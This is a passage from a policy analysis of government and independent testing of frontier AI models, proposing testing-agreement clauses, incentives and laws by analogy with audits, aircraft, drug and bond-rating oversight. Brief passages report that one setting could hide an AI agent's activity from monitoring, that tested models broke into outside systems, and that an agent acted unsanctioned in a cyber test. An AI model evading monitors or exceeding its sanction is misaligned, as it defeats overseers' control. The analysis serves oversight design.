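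The Boeing case is a warning against relying on shared goals. Boeing, its customers and the FAA all wanted an aircraft that wouldn't crash, and Boeing had a great deal to lose if it did. Its best-selling jet was grounded and it lost billions of dollars, according to Levin (2020), *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*. But a manufacturer feels production pressure every day, while a crash is a remote possibility until it happens.

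The FAA also had the legal power to keep the MAX on the ground, a power to block products that CAISI lacks. But a regulator can refuse a certificate only over a problem it knows about and understands, so this power is much less useful when the firm controls what the regulator learns. Levin reports that investigators found deception by Boeing as well as errors in government oversight.

The investigation of the two crashes is good evidence of how a delegated check can fail, but it can't show how often that happens. An accident investigation starts from a disaster and works backward, and it has no comparison group of similar aircraft that only government engineers checked. Independent engineers might have accepted some of the same mistaken assumptions. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* notes that Democratic staff wrote the report, although it criticizes the FAA's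 oversight under presidents of both parties.

### Drug reviews with a deadline

At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), government employees decide whether a company may sell a new drug, and the company can't choose its reviewers. But since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the reviews, and in return the agency has promised to follow a timetable. A company owes the fee whether or not the agency approves the drug, so the fee gives reviewers no direct reason to approve it.

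The FDA's review deadlines may have a separate effect. The agency promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or within six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law requires it to meet these deadlines. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University and his colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs that received more time. One possible reason is that reviewers with a few days left approve drugs they still have doubts about.

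The FDA disputed the finding and pointed out mistakes in the data. In a letter to the journal that July, Carpenter acknowledged mistakes but said that the FDA's own records also contained errors and that his conclusion still held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems, such as ones requiring a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a drug's label.

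Fifteen percent of 88 drugs is about 13. Reclassifying one drug would change the rate by more than a percentage point, so a few errors in the records could noticeably change the result.

Even if the pattern is real, the deadline may not have caused it. Reviewers probably take longest over drugs with borderline evidence, and those drugs might have caused more trouble however long the review lasted. Comparing them with drugs approved after the deadline partly answers this objection, because the hardest cases should often run past it. But nobody assigned drugs to early or late approval at random, so the study can't rule out this explanation. It also doesn't show that deadlines did more harm than good, since they got useful drugs to patients sooner.

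The FDA's deadlines put less pressure on reviewers in one respect than the deadline OpenAI has proposed for CAISI. If FDA reviewers miss a deadline, the drug stays off the market while they finish. Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer could launch its model if CAISI ran late. CAISI testers who needed more time would have to choose between reporting on incomplete evidence and reporting after the public had the model.

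### Bond ratings paid for by the borrower

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. A better rating lets a company borrow more cheaply. Rating agencies used to charge investors, who wanted to know which bonds were risky. In 1970, Moody's started charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

The four-year gap allowed Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, to separate the effect of the payment model from changes in the economy. They looked at corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 and compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bond:

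**effect of the switch = (S&P − Moody's, after July 1974) − (S&P − Moody's, before July 1974)**

Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterward they rose until the two no longer differed. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. If companies in general had become safer borrowers, both agencies' ratings should have risen and the difference between them should have stayed the same.

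The higher ratings lowered companies' interest rates by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the typical company $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if S&P was trying to please its best customers.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a less suspicious explanation. It argues that a company paying an agency under contract may also share information the public doesn't have. S&P's earlier ratings could then have been too low because it had less information. The study found that more optimistic ratings from agencies paid by issuers predicted higher profits later. These agencies also became relatively better at predicting which companies would default, and at doing so in time.

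Both accounts may be partly right, since a paying customer can supply better information and still expect a favor. The pattern in S&P's ratings is consistent with both, because the companies that paid the highest fees may also have shared the most information.

Later evidence is harder to explain by better information. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2014) found that Moody's ratings became more favorable to issuers than S&P's after Moody's went public. Issuers were already paying both agencies by then. The difference was again larger for clients where Moody's had a greater conflict of interest, and there was little evidence that the higher ratings were more informative.

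Duflo and colleagues also cite research by Griffin and Tang on a rating agency's assessments of collateralized debt obligations, investments built from bundles of loans. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these investments more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and the difference between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. The surveillance team could apparently see the risk, but its assessments weren't the ratings that investors received.

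### How these checks compare with AI testing

The table also includes the outside auditors that six companies promised to hire under the White House Accord of September 2026. Those companies choose their own auditors, so they are in much the same position as Gujarat's factories under the old system.

| Check | Who chose the checker | Who paid | Who could stop the product or plant | What was measured | Finding |
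|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits, old system | The factory | The factory | The regulator | Auditors' readings against engineers' readings | 29% of readings falsely "compliant" |
| Gujarat audits, new system | The researchers, at random | A central pool | The regulator | The same, plus later emissions | About 80% fewer false "compliant" readings; emissions down 0.21 standard deviations |
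| 737 MAX | Boeing, under FAA supervision | Boeing | The FAA | Causes of two crashes | Failures by both Boeing and the FAA |
| Drug reviews | The FDA | Companies, through fees, and taxpayers | The FDA | Safety problems after approval | More problems after approvals near a deadline; disputed |
| Bond ratings after the switch | The company issuing the bond | The company issuing the bond | Nobody, but a poor rating made borrowing more expensive | S&P's ratings against Moody's for the same bond | S&P's ratings rose by a fifth of a category; the reason is disputed |
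| CAISI and UK AISI tests | The government, if the developer agrees | Mostly the government | The developer, under the testing agreement | Dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards | Many repairs; no public case of a delayed launch |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | The developer | The developer | The developer | Whether internal controls work | No results yet |

#### Testers who need access instead of fees

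Developers don't usually pay CAISI or UK AISI, so neither institute loses income if it writes a critical report. The institutes therefore lack the most obvious reason Gujarat's auditors had to falsify their readings. But both institutes need developers to hand over the next model. A developer that disliked a report could deliver that model late or help less with the tests, much as a factory could hire a more agreeable auditor.

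This pressure is probably weaker than the pressure on a private auditor. A government scientist still gets paid if a developer refuses access, and UK AISI published its unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra even though it will want to test OpenAI's later models. An institute's leaders may feel the pressure more than its scientists do, because they have to show ministers that the institute still has access to the best models.

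The Gujarat results apply more directly to auditors whom a developer hires. Such an auditor can lose a large client by writing an unwelcome report, and because there are only a few large developers to work for, a reputation for strictness could hurt its business. However, Duflo and colleagues note that when a market has only a few well-known auditors, each can have a stronger reason to protect its reputation for accuracy. They add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight.

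The bond research also suggests that distance from the developer has a drawback. When OpenAI and Anthropic let government testers see how their safeguards worked and talk to their engineers, the testers found flaws they might otherwise have missed. A tester who never dealt with the developer would be under less pressure but would also know less. Gujarat's new system avoided this tradeoff because an auditor needed little from the factory except permission to take a sample.

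#### Rechecking without a safety standard

A pollution reading of 200 milligrams per cubic meter breaks a limit of 150. Most of what AI testers measure has no comparable limit, and experts disagree about how much help with hacking or biology is too much. An AI tester who wants to please a developer could therefore do so without inventing a number, by choosing easier tasks, stopping after the first week, or describing a worrying result in mild language.

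The researchers in Gujarat needed an agreed limit to calculate the share of false "compliant" results. But their engineers could check an auditor's measurements without one, by measuring the same pollutant at the same place and comparing the two numbers. A second team could likewise repeat part of an AI test and see whether it gets similar results, even if nobody agrees on what result would be safe.

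In one way this should be easier with AI, because a developer can keep a fixed version of a model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But the test conditions have to match closely. UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra showed that clearer instructions can change a result enormously, so two teams that worded their instructions differently could get different results even if both were honest.

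Rechecks of AI tests would also have to be more frequent than in Gujarat. If each audit visit has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who invents readings on ten visits has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of escaping any recheck. But a tester who slants one report on an important model has an 80% chance of escaping. Frontier developers launch only a few major models a year, so rechecking one report in five would leave the reports on most of them unexamined.

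Unannounced visits have no simple equivalent in AI testing either. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls on the day of the visit. The engineers came without warning to prevent this. A developer always knows when it is handing over an unreleased model and can choose which version to send. After the launch, testers can repeat some tests on the version that customers use to look for differences, but this would be too late to affect the release.

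#### What happens after an honest report

In the United States, a developer doesn't need a license to release a model, so a bad result from CAISI doesn't by itself threaten a launch. This is the biggest obstacle to applying the Gujarat emissions results here. Better information changed how the dirtiest factories behaved because the board was already willing to cut off their electricity. Factories that expected only a warning letter seem to have changed little.

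More accurate AI tests might therefore have less effect on launches than more accurate audits had on pollution. They would still have some effect, because a developer may fix a flaw for its own reasons once it knows about it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. A factory owner usually already knew that the plant was dirty and learned nothing useful from an honest report.

The US government can still act against a model through other laws, as Anthropic discovered in June 2026. But developers have no public guide to which test results could lead to export controls, so they can't tell how much safer a model would have to be to avoid them. The Gujarat board's penalties, by contrast, became more likely as pollution rose, which gave the worst polluters the strongest reason to improve. The threat of export controls gives developers a reason to stay on good terms with officials, but a much less precise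 reason to fix a particular problem.

The 737 MAX shows why a license alone wouldn't solve the problem. The FAA could have refused to approve the aircraft but approved it, partly because Boeing controlled much of the information and employed many of the checkers. Gujarat's board also had strong powers under the old system, but it did little more than formally review the audit reports because it didn't believe them. If CAISI could block a release but still depended on developers to tell it where to look, it could end up in a similar position.

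## Which contract terms would bring the two sides' interests closer?

The most useful contract terms would make thorough tests less burdensome for the developer and shallow ones easier for outsiders to spot. A developer that is free to refuse an agreement would probably refuse one with large fines, though fines could work in theory. Independent evaluators working inside the companies could see far more than government testers usually do, but current proposals leave open who would select them and who could dismiss them.

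Nine clauses would fill most of the gaps in the published agreements. The sample wordings below are illustrations and don't come from any signed agreement.

### When a test is due

> The developer will notify the institute within five working days when a model scores above an agreed level on any listed test, or has improved by more than an agreed amount since the last model the institute tested.

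Without a clause like this, the developer decides which models are important enough to hand over. The trigger should also cover changes around the model, such as new tools, more computing power for each answer and looser permissions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists these among the changes that could make an earlier assessment out of date.

If even small changes to a model triggered a new test, a small institute would have too many minor updates to check, but if only large changes did, it would miss dangerous models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts don't yet agree on how large a change should prompt a new check.

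A developer could technically comply but avoid testing by releasing a series of small updates. If an improvement of five points triggers a test, four updates of three points each would add 12 points without triggering one. Measuring improvement from the last model the institute tested closes this loophole. A developer could also delay the listed tests or run them half-heartedly, and outsiders would find this hard to detect. The institute should therefore be able to run a short automated screening of its own, and to test at least one model every six months regardless of scores.

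### How many days the testers get

> The institute will have at least 20 working days with a working, near-final model. This period will end at least five working days before anyone outside the company receives the model.

Outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks to test a model and often get only days, according to Brundage and colleagues. A minimum testing period would cost the developer much less if the government tested while the developer was still running its own tests. In the earlier cost-of-delay example, if 20 of the 30 days overlapped with internal testing, the launch would be delayed by only ten days, and the developer would come out $50 million ahead.

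If testing starts early, the model may change before release, so the testers would need to reserve the last few days to repeat their most important tests on the final version.

The developer could also provide 20 days of very poor access. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators struggling with severe usage limits, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and model updates that invalidate earlier results. The agreement could pause the testing period whenever access fails. But testers could then prolong a test by complaining about every fault, so the agreement would also need a maximum length and a mediator who settles disputes within a day or two.

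### Who chooses the tests

> The institute chooses the tests and may add to them as it learns more. The developer may object only on legal or security grounds, and may not keep the questions or train on them.

A developer that knows what the government will test may move its safety staff to those areas. To discourage this, the institute could add one more danger to each test and name it only on the first day. Every safety team would then know that its work might be checked.

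Developers would lose some predictability, and a badly designed test could raise a false alarm just before launch. Setting the methods in advance, as UK AISI already does, would reduce this risk. The institute could also let the developer correct factual errors in a draft, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits.

A developer might give the testers a free choice and secretly record their questions to train a later model. Testers can hide distinctive phrases, known as canary data, in the questions and check whether later models recognize them. A developer that cheated carefully could remove the phrases before training, so this check would mostly catch accidental or careless use.

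### What the testers can see and change

> The institute will receive at least the same access as the developer's staff who assess the same danger. This includes a helpful-only version of the model and the version planned for release. The developer will explain any refusal of access in writing.

A contract that gives government testers the same access as the company's own staff doesn't need to list every tool in advance. If the developer gives its safety team a new way to inspect a model next year, the testers get it too. Charnock and colleagues recommend this parity for evaluators who work inside a company. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments may soon struggle to verify claims about whether people can keep control of a model, even one the government is buying. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from such access, but its argument can be judged separately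 from that interest.

Deep access creates security risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the ability to change a model's internal workings as the most dangerous kind, because an intruder could remove its safeguards or plant hidden behavior. Asking the model questions is among the least dangerous. A developer could therefore require testers to do the most sensitive work on company machines in its offices. Software that protects both the model and the test questions would help, but Anthropic and UK AISI have so far tried it only on small systems that aren't in commercial use.

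Giving testers the same access as the company's own safety team would help little if that team was badly equipped, so the agreement needs to list the minimum that testers must get. A company could also comply with the agreement's wording but not its purpose by giving testers a different model from the one customers will get. Researchers are working on ways to identify a model from its answers, but Brundage and colleagues say the limits of these methods need more study.

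A developer that refuses to give testers access could face consequences without a lawsuit. If a company withholds access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do. A government report could likewise state that testers couldn't rule out a particular danger because the developer didn't let them fine-tune the model.

### A written reply before launch

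> Before release, a named senior executive will state in writing, for each serious finding, what the developer has changed, what it will change and by when, or why it accepts the risk.

This clause lets the developer decide whether to launch. It is easy to comply with if the developer has repaired the flaw, and much harder if an executive has to sign a statement accepting the danger. Under this clause, OpenAI would have had to say whether it changed anything in GPT-6 Astra because of UK AISI's finding about simulated attacks.

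The executive's lawyers may worry that the reply will end up in court. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which a federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An agreement can require the institute to warn the developer of such a demand and to ask the court for confidentiality, but the court may refuse.

The agreement should require the company to give reasons and evidence when it responds to a finding. Otherwise, the company could comply by writing, "We have reviewed this finding and consider the risk acceptable." The agreement should also give the testers time to try any fix and comment on the response. The company's board should see the response and the testers' comments, since directors can overrule an executive who is rushing.

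### Publication on a fixed date

> The institute will publish its findings within 30 days of release, whatever they are. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but may not remove a finding because it is unfavorable.

A developer can now earn much the same reputation from a one-day test as from a thorough one. Customers could tell the two apart if a report stated how many days the test lasted, which version was tested, any refusals and any unfixed flaws. A fixed publication date would also bind the government, which stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026.

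Existing redaction terms vary. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, helped investigate the behavior of OpenAI's models under terms that let the company remove almost any nonpublic information. But it published a broader report on four developers without needing their approval.

Detailed test reports can reveal attack methods and take time to prepare. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests publishing high-level summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. The paper covers models that companies use internally, but the same division would suit test reports.

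A developer could still defeat the clause if it were allowed to withdraw before publication. The paper on embedded assessments by Charnock and colleagues discusses an exit clause that would let the developer block the findings but require it to disclose that the assessment took place. Suppose an institute tests ten models and finds serious problems in three. If those three developers block their reports, the public sees seven good reports and three notices that an assessment took place. An experienced buyer might treat the missing reports as a warning, but many readers would notice only the seven good ones.

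### Keeping testers apart from buyers

> People who test a developer's models will take no part in deciding whether the government buys those models. They will not give test questions or unpublished findings to purchasing staff, except to prevent imminent harm.

A developer will be more open about a weakness if revealing it can't lose the developer a government contract. The clause would also keep purchasing staff from passing test questions to a supplier they want to succeed. Companies planning a merger use similar "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions that it could improperly influence.

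The drawback is that an agency might buy a model without knowing what the government's own testers had found. Giving every agency the same final report would solve much of this problem. The separation could also fail if the two groups share a boss who tells each what the other knows. A written record of the groups' contacts, open to government auditors, would make such sharing harder to hide.

Even a well-kept separation wouldn't have protected Anthropic in June 2026, because the officials who suspended its models were using export controls rather than acting as buyers. A government is unlikely to promise to ignore a serious danger, so the clause can reduce a developer's fear of reprisal but not remove it.

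### Limits on changing sides

> A person who leads a test may not do paid work for the developer of the tested model, or for a direct competitor of that developer, for 12 months afterward. No one may lead a test of a former employer's model within 12 months of leaving that employer.

A tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to write a lenient report, and one who joins a competitor may take valuable secrets along. American law already bars certain senior bank examiners from paid work for a bank they have supervised until a year has passed.

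A complete ban on former employees of AI companies would lose much of the expertise that makes government testing useful, because the field has so few experts. Both Collin Burns, who briefly led CAISI, and Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, came from companies whose models it tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical work on an audit without leading it, and that the lead auditor should hold no shares in the company.

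An institute could get around the rule by naming a leader who does little while a former employee runs the test. Requiring the leader to sign the findings personally would make that arrangement less attractive.

### Notice before leaving

> Either side may leave on 90 days' written notice. The agreement continues to cover every model that reached the trigger before the notice expired.

Under the British memorandum, Google DeepMind could stop cooperating the week before an inconvenient test. A notice period longer than the usual time between the trigger for testing and the model's launch would prevent this.

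A binding agreement would tie the developer to a government it might no longer trust, so the developer should be able to leave at once if the government's testing institute leaks its model. The government would have to keep enough testers to finish the work, even if it decided to cut the program.

A developer could give notice the day after signing and then decide model by model whether to renew. Publishing every notice would at least show customers what the developer was doing.

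### Could a fine keep the developer to its word?

Suppose the agreement is a binding contract with a fine for breaking it. A developer that cares only about money will keep its promise if:

**q × F ≥ G**

G is what the developer gains by breaking the promise, F is the fine, and q is the chance that the government detects the breach and can prove it. In the cost-of-delay example, refusing the test saves the developer $150 million. If q is 60%, the fine must be at least $250 million, because 60% of $250 million is $150 million.

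The fine needed to deter a breach depends heavily on how clearly the agreement is written. The government would almost certainly notice a missed delivery date, so a fine of little more than $150 million would be enough. If the government had only a 10% chance of proving that engineers had withheld help, the fine would have to be $1.5 billion. If a competitor's launch raised the gain from breach to $450 million, even a 60% chance of detection would require a fine of $750 million.

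The threat of losing future cooperation can replace part of the fine. If the government ends the partnership when it detects a breach, and the partnership is worth $80 million to the developer, a fine of $170 million is enough. If the government also has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an honest developer in breach, being honest reduces the chance of a fine by only 55 percentage points, so the fine must rise to about $273 million. An honest developer would then expect to lose about $14 million per launch.

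#### Why nobody might sign

The developer in the example has no reason to agree to the $250 million fine, because it loses nothing if it doesn't sign. If it signs and keeps its promise, it ends up $150 million worse off than if it had refused the test. If it signs and breaks its promise, it can expect to pay $150 million in fines.

A developer that signed alone would also give its competitors an advantage. Anthropic has already found such a position uncomfortable. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company no longer commits to withholding a potentially unsafe model if another developer has already released one. Anthropic had written the original commitment itself and faced no fine for breaking it.

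### What could a government offer instead?

A reward can persuade a developer to sign and also give it something to lose. Suppose the government offers a developer $200 million and withdraws the reward if it detects a breach. If waiting to release the model costs the developer $150 million, it gains $50 million by keeping its promise. If it breaks the promise, it avoids that cost and has a 40% chance of keeping the reward, for an average gain of $80 million. It would therefore sign and then cheat. The reward would have to be at least $250 million to prevent this. A $150 million reward combined with a $100 million fine for a detected breach would also be just enough.

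#### Faster review

The government could offer a shorter test to developers that cooperated well in earlier ones. Cutting the test from 30 days to 15 would save the developer in the example $150 million in lost business. But if each day of testing adds equally to the chance of finding the flaw, society's net gain would fall from $700 million to $350 million. A developer might also have a good record only because the earlier tests were too shallow to find anything.

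Speeding up other steps, such as officials' decisions about which trusted partners may receive a model early, would be safer than speeding up the test.

#### Eligibility for government purchases

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defense. Governments could require a testing agreement in the same way. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts were worth up to $200 million each, and only part of that would be profit. One such contract therefore couldn't supply the $250 million reward in the example, but access to the whole federal market might.

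This would not influence a developer that doesn't sell to the government. It would also bring purchasing officials back into testing, which the separation clause is meant to prevent. To limit their involvement, the institute could tell them only whether the developer had followed the agreed procedure, not what the tests found.

#### Legal protection

A law could reduce what a developer owes victims if the developer had submitted its model for testing. In the example, the flaw costs the developer $200 million on average, and a thorough test halves that. If the law also halved the developer's loss whenever the government had tested the model, the developer would save $100 million even if the testers found nothing. A thorough test would save it only $50 million more, half of what the same test would save it without the law.

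Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies "something for nothing" in this way. They think the case for protection is strongest when a customer deliberately misuses a model and the best available safeguards couldn't plausibly have prevented it.

#### Access to computer chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a much stronger inducement. Governments could let a company gather the advanced chips needed to train a frontier model only if it accepted oversight. Few developers could realistically refuse, so the agreement would hardly be voluntary. The rule would also have less effect on companies that already owned enough chips for their next model.

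### Who pays when testing goes wrong?

Outside evaluators may fear that a company will sue them or suspend their accounts for attacking its model. They usually have far less money than the developer, so even a weak lawsuit could ruin them. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators might then refuse to test the most dangerous models, which most need an independent check.

In a "safe harbor" clause, the developer promises to take no action against testers who act in good faith, stay within the agreed rules and protect confidential information. Companies can make this promise without a new law, but they could also make it nearly worthless by defining the permitted tests so narrowly that any realistic attack falls outside them. Short reporting deadlines could have a similar effect. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to tell the developer about certain dangerous capabilities within a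 set number of hours, and an honest tester could lose protection by taking too long to confirm a result.

An agreement between the developer and the tester can't settle what they owe to anyone else the test harms. This is a practical problem, since models under test broke into outside organizations' systems in 2026, and the AI Security Institute has reported unsanctioned behavior by an AI agent in one of its own cyber tests. Brundage and colleagues say that a safe harbor must not leave victims with nobody to hold responsible, but their principles don't include a rule for splitting compensation between the developer and the tester.

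A sensible starting point would be for the party running the test's computers to compensate the victim of an accident. That party could then recover money from the other side if, for example, the other side had misdescribed the model's abilities. Suppose a $1 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $20 million accident from 10% to 1%. It would save $1.8 million on average, so a party paying for the whole accident would take the precaution. If the two sides split the bill equally, the precaution would save that party only $900,000, less than the $1 million it costs, and the party would have a reason to skip it.

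The rule works only if the responsible party can pay. A $20 million accident would cost more than CAISI's annual budget, and fear of one could make the institute avoid its most important tests. The government would therefore have to cover such losses separately or buy insurance. Insurance may be hard to find, because some insurers are moving to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies.

### Would independent evaluators do better?

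An embedded evaluator works inside the developer's offices, with much the same access as an employee. Charnock and colleagues describe the first such assessment, in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found that changing a single setting could hide an agent's activity from most of the monitoring. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed another bug within a day of hearing about it.

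In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the behavior of OpenAI's agents during the attack on Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days at the company but needed six. They couldn't question the model involved, and they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access. An evaluator with ongoing access doesn't need a new agreement for each launch and can examine models that the company uses internally but never releases.

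The evaluator might also become friendly with the people it is supposed to criticize. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluator's colleagues who work elsewhere review its findings. They also recommend that evaluators control their own reports, publish at least every three months and accept no payment tied to their findings. But they make no recommendation about who should select the evaluator or who may dismiss it. Under a voluntary pledge, the developer can presumably do both. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two of its own inspectors at every nuclear plant.

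#### Auditors for the whole company

Brundage and colleagues propose a profession of private auditors who would examine a developer's security, management and internal use of AI as well as its models. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the two highest aren't yet technically possible, partly because auditors can't be sure a company has shown them everything.

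AI evaluators now get most of their funding from donations and payments from developers. The proposal calls for standard terms that make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. It also lists other possible funding sources, including insurers, customers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator, but recommends none of them.

Each source would have its own bias. Insurers want to know how likely they are to pay a claim, but their losses stop at the policy limit, so they have little financial reason to care about the largest disasters. A levy paid into a common fund would be closer to the system that reduced false pollution reports in Gujarat. Even a levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's $47 billion in annual revenue would raise $47 million, about three times CAISI's budget.

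#### RUSI's rules for secure access

Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, with support from Google. It drew on 39 experts, including people from AI companies, and covers private evaluators but not government regulators. It matches each kind of access with security measures such as expiring passwords, staff vetting and rules for ending an evaluation. These measures could remove a developer's best excuse for refusing deep access, but they wouldn't give it a reason to want a critical evaluator.

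| Design | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can dismiss the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (Charnock and colleagues; company pledges) | No stated rule; presumably the developer | No named payer; no payment tied to findings | No stated rule; presumably the developer |
| Frontier AI auditing (Brundage and colleagues) | The company for now, with standard terms to limit shopping around | Undecided; developers and donors pay today | An oversight body could withdraw an auditor's credentials |
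| RUSI framework (Hurel and colleagues) | In effect the developer, which grants access | Not among its listed controls | Both sides are responsible for termination procedures |

Governments and developers could combine the better parts of these designs. An institute could pick the evaluator from an accredited list, and a levy could pay for the work. The developer could remove an individual only for a security breach and would have to accept a replacement. It might reasonably ask for the right to reject a candidate with ties to a competitor. The agreement would have to limit the number of rejections, because a developer that could keep rejecting candidates until it liked one would still be choosing its own evaluator.

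## When does a testing agreement need a law behind it?

A testing agreement needs a law behind it when a developer would lose more by keeping the agreement than by walking away from it. Many useful tests don't put a developer in that position, and OpenAI and Anthropic fixed serious flaws without being compelled to. But a voluntary agreement can't bind a developer that never signs or make a competitor delay its release too. Of the laws passed so far, only the European Union's lets a government demand access to a model for testing and fine a developer that refuses. The new American state laws require disclosure or audits, and Congress has not passed any of the bills on testing.

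### What can a law do that an agreement can't?

Under an agreement, a developer that refuses a test loses the government's help and perhaps some goodwill. A statute can give an institute the right to examine any model that meets a legal definition, whether or not the developer agrees. It can also punish a refusal with a fine or a sales ban.

A statute can also put the same duty on competitors. In the earlier example of two competing developers, each ends up $30 million ahead if both wait for a 30-day test, but a developer that waits alone ends up $150 million behind. Each developer makes $150 million more by skipping the test than by waiting, whatever the other does.

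Suppose a law requires both developers to wait for the test, and a developer that skips it loses $160 million in fines on average. Each developer now does better by waiting, so both wait, nobody pays a fine, and each is $30 million better off than if both had skipped the test. They couldn't have reached this result by promising each other to wait, because neither could punish the other for cheating.

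But the law has to cover any competitor that could take substantial business from the developers. If a third developer that the law didn't cover launched during those 30 days and took half of the business that a competitor normally would, waiting would cost each of the other two $7 million a day instead of $4 million. Each would finish $60 million behind. They would still obey the law to avoid the fine, but would have a good reason to lobby against it.

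### What Europe can compel

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and reduce the risks they find.

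Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to enforce these duties. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. It may do this if the developer's documents don't show whether the company has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation.

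The developer has to test its own model, but even with these powers in place, it can release the model without the Commission having examined it. The Commission is more like a factory inspector, who can enter at any time but doesn't approve each product.

A developer with a turnover of $40 billion faces a maximum fine of $1.2 billion. If it would gain $150 million by breaking the rules, as in the cost-of-delay example, the fine deters it only if the violation has at least a 12.5% chance of being detected and proved, since 12.5% of $1.2 billion is $150 million.

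That figure assumes the Commission would impose the maximum fine. If the developer expected a quarter of the maximum, or $300 million, detection would have to be 50% likely to deter it. If the developer expected a tenth, or $120 million, even certain detection wouldn't deter it. And if a competitor's launch raised the gain to $450 million, the maximum fine would deter the developer only if detection were at least 37.5% likely.

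A fine set as a percentage of turnover also deters a small developer less than a large one if both gain the same amount from an early launch. A company with a turnover of $2 billion would risk a fine of at most $60 million, which is less than a gain of $150 million. A sales restriction might deter it more. If Europe supplied a quarter of the $10 million a day in the example, losing that market for 60 days would cost the company $150 million.

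A developer can avoid its duties under EU law by launching a model elsewhere first. European customers would then wait for the model while Americans used it untested, so the EU's law can't substitute for an American one.

### What the states require

Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

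From 2028, these large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements for its framework. This audit is different from testing a model, because a developer could pass by following a weak framework.

The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its text before final passage, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but lets the developer restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

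The Illinois law could nevertheless strengthen a voluntary testing agreement. A large developer must comply with its own framework, which has to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If it promised there to give CAISI 20 working days with every new model, breaking that promise could bring a penalty. However, a developer can change its framework and has 30 days to publish the change with a justification, so it could apparently drop the promise, launch the model, and publish its reasons a few weeks later.

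The penalties are also small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that loses $10 million for each day of delay would recover the maximum first penalty by launching two and a half hours sooner.

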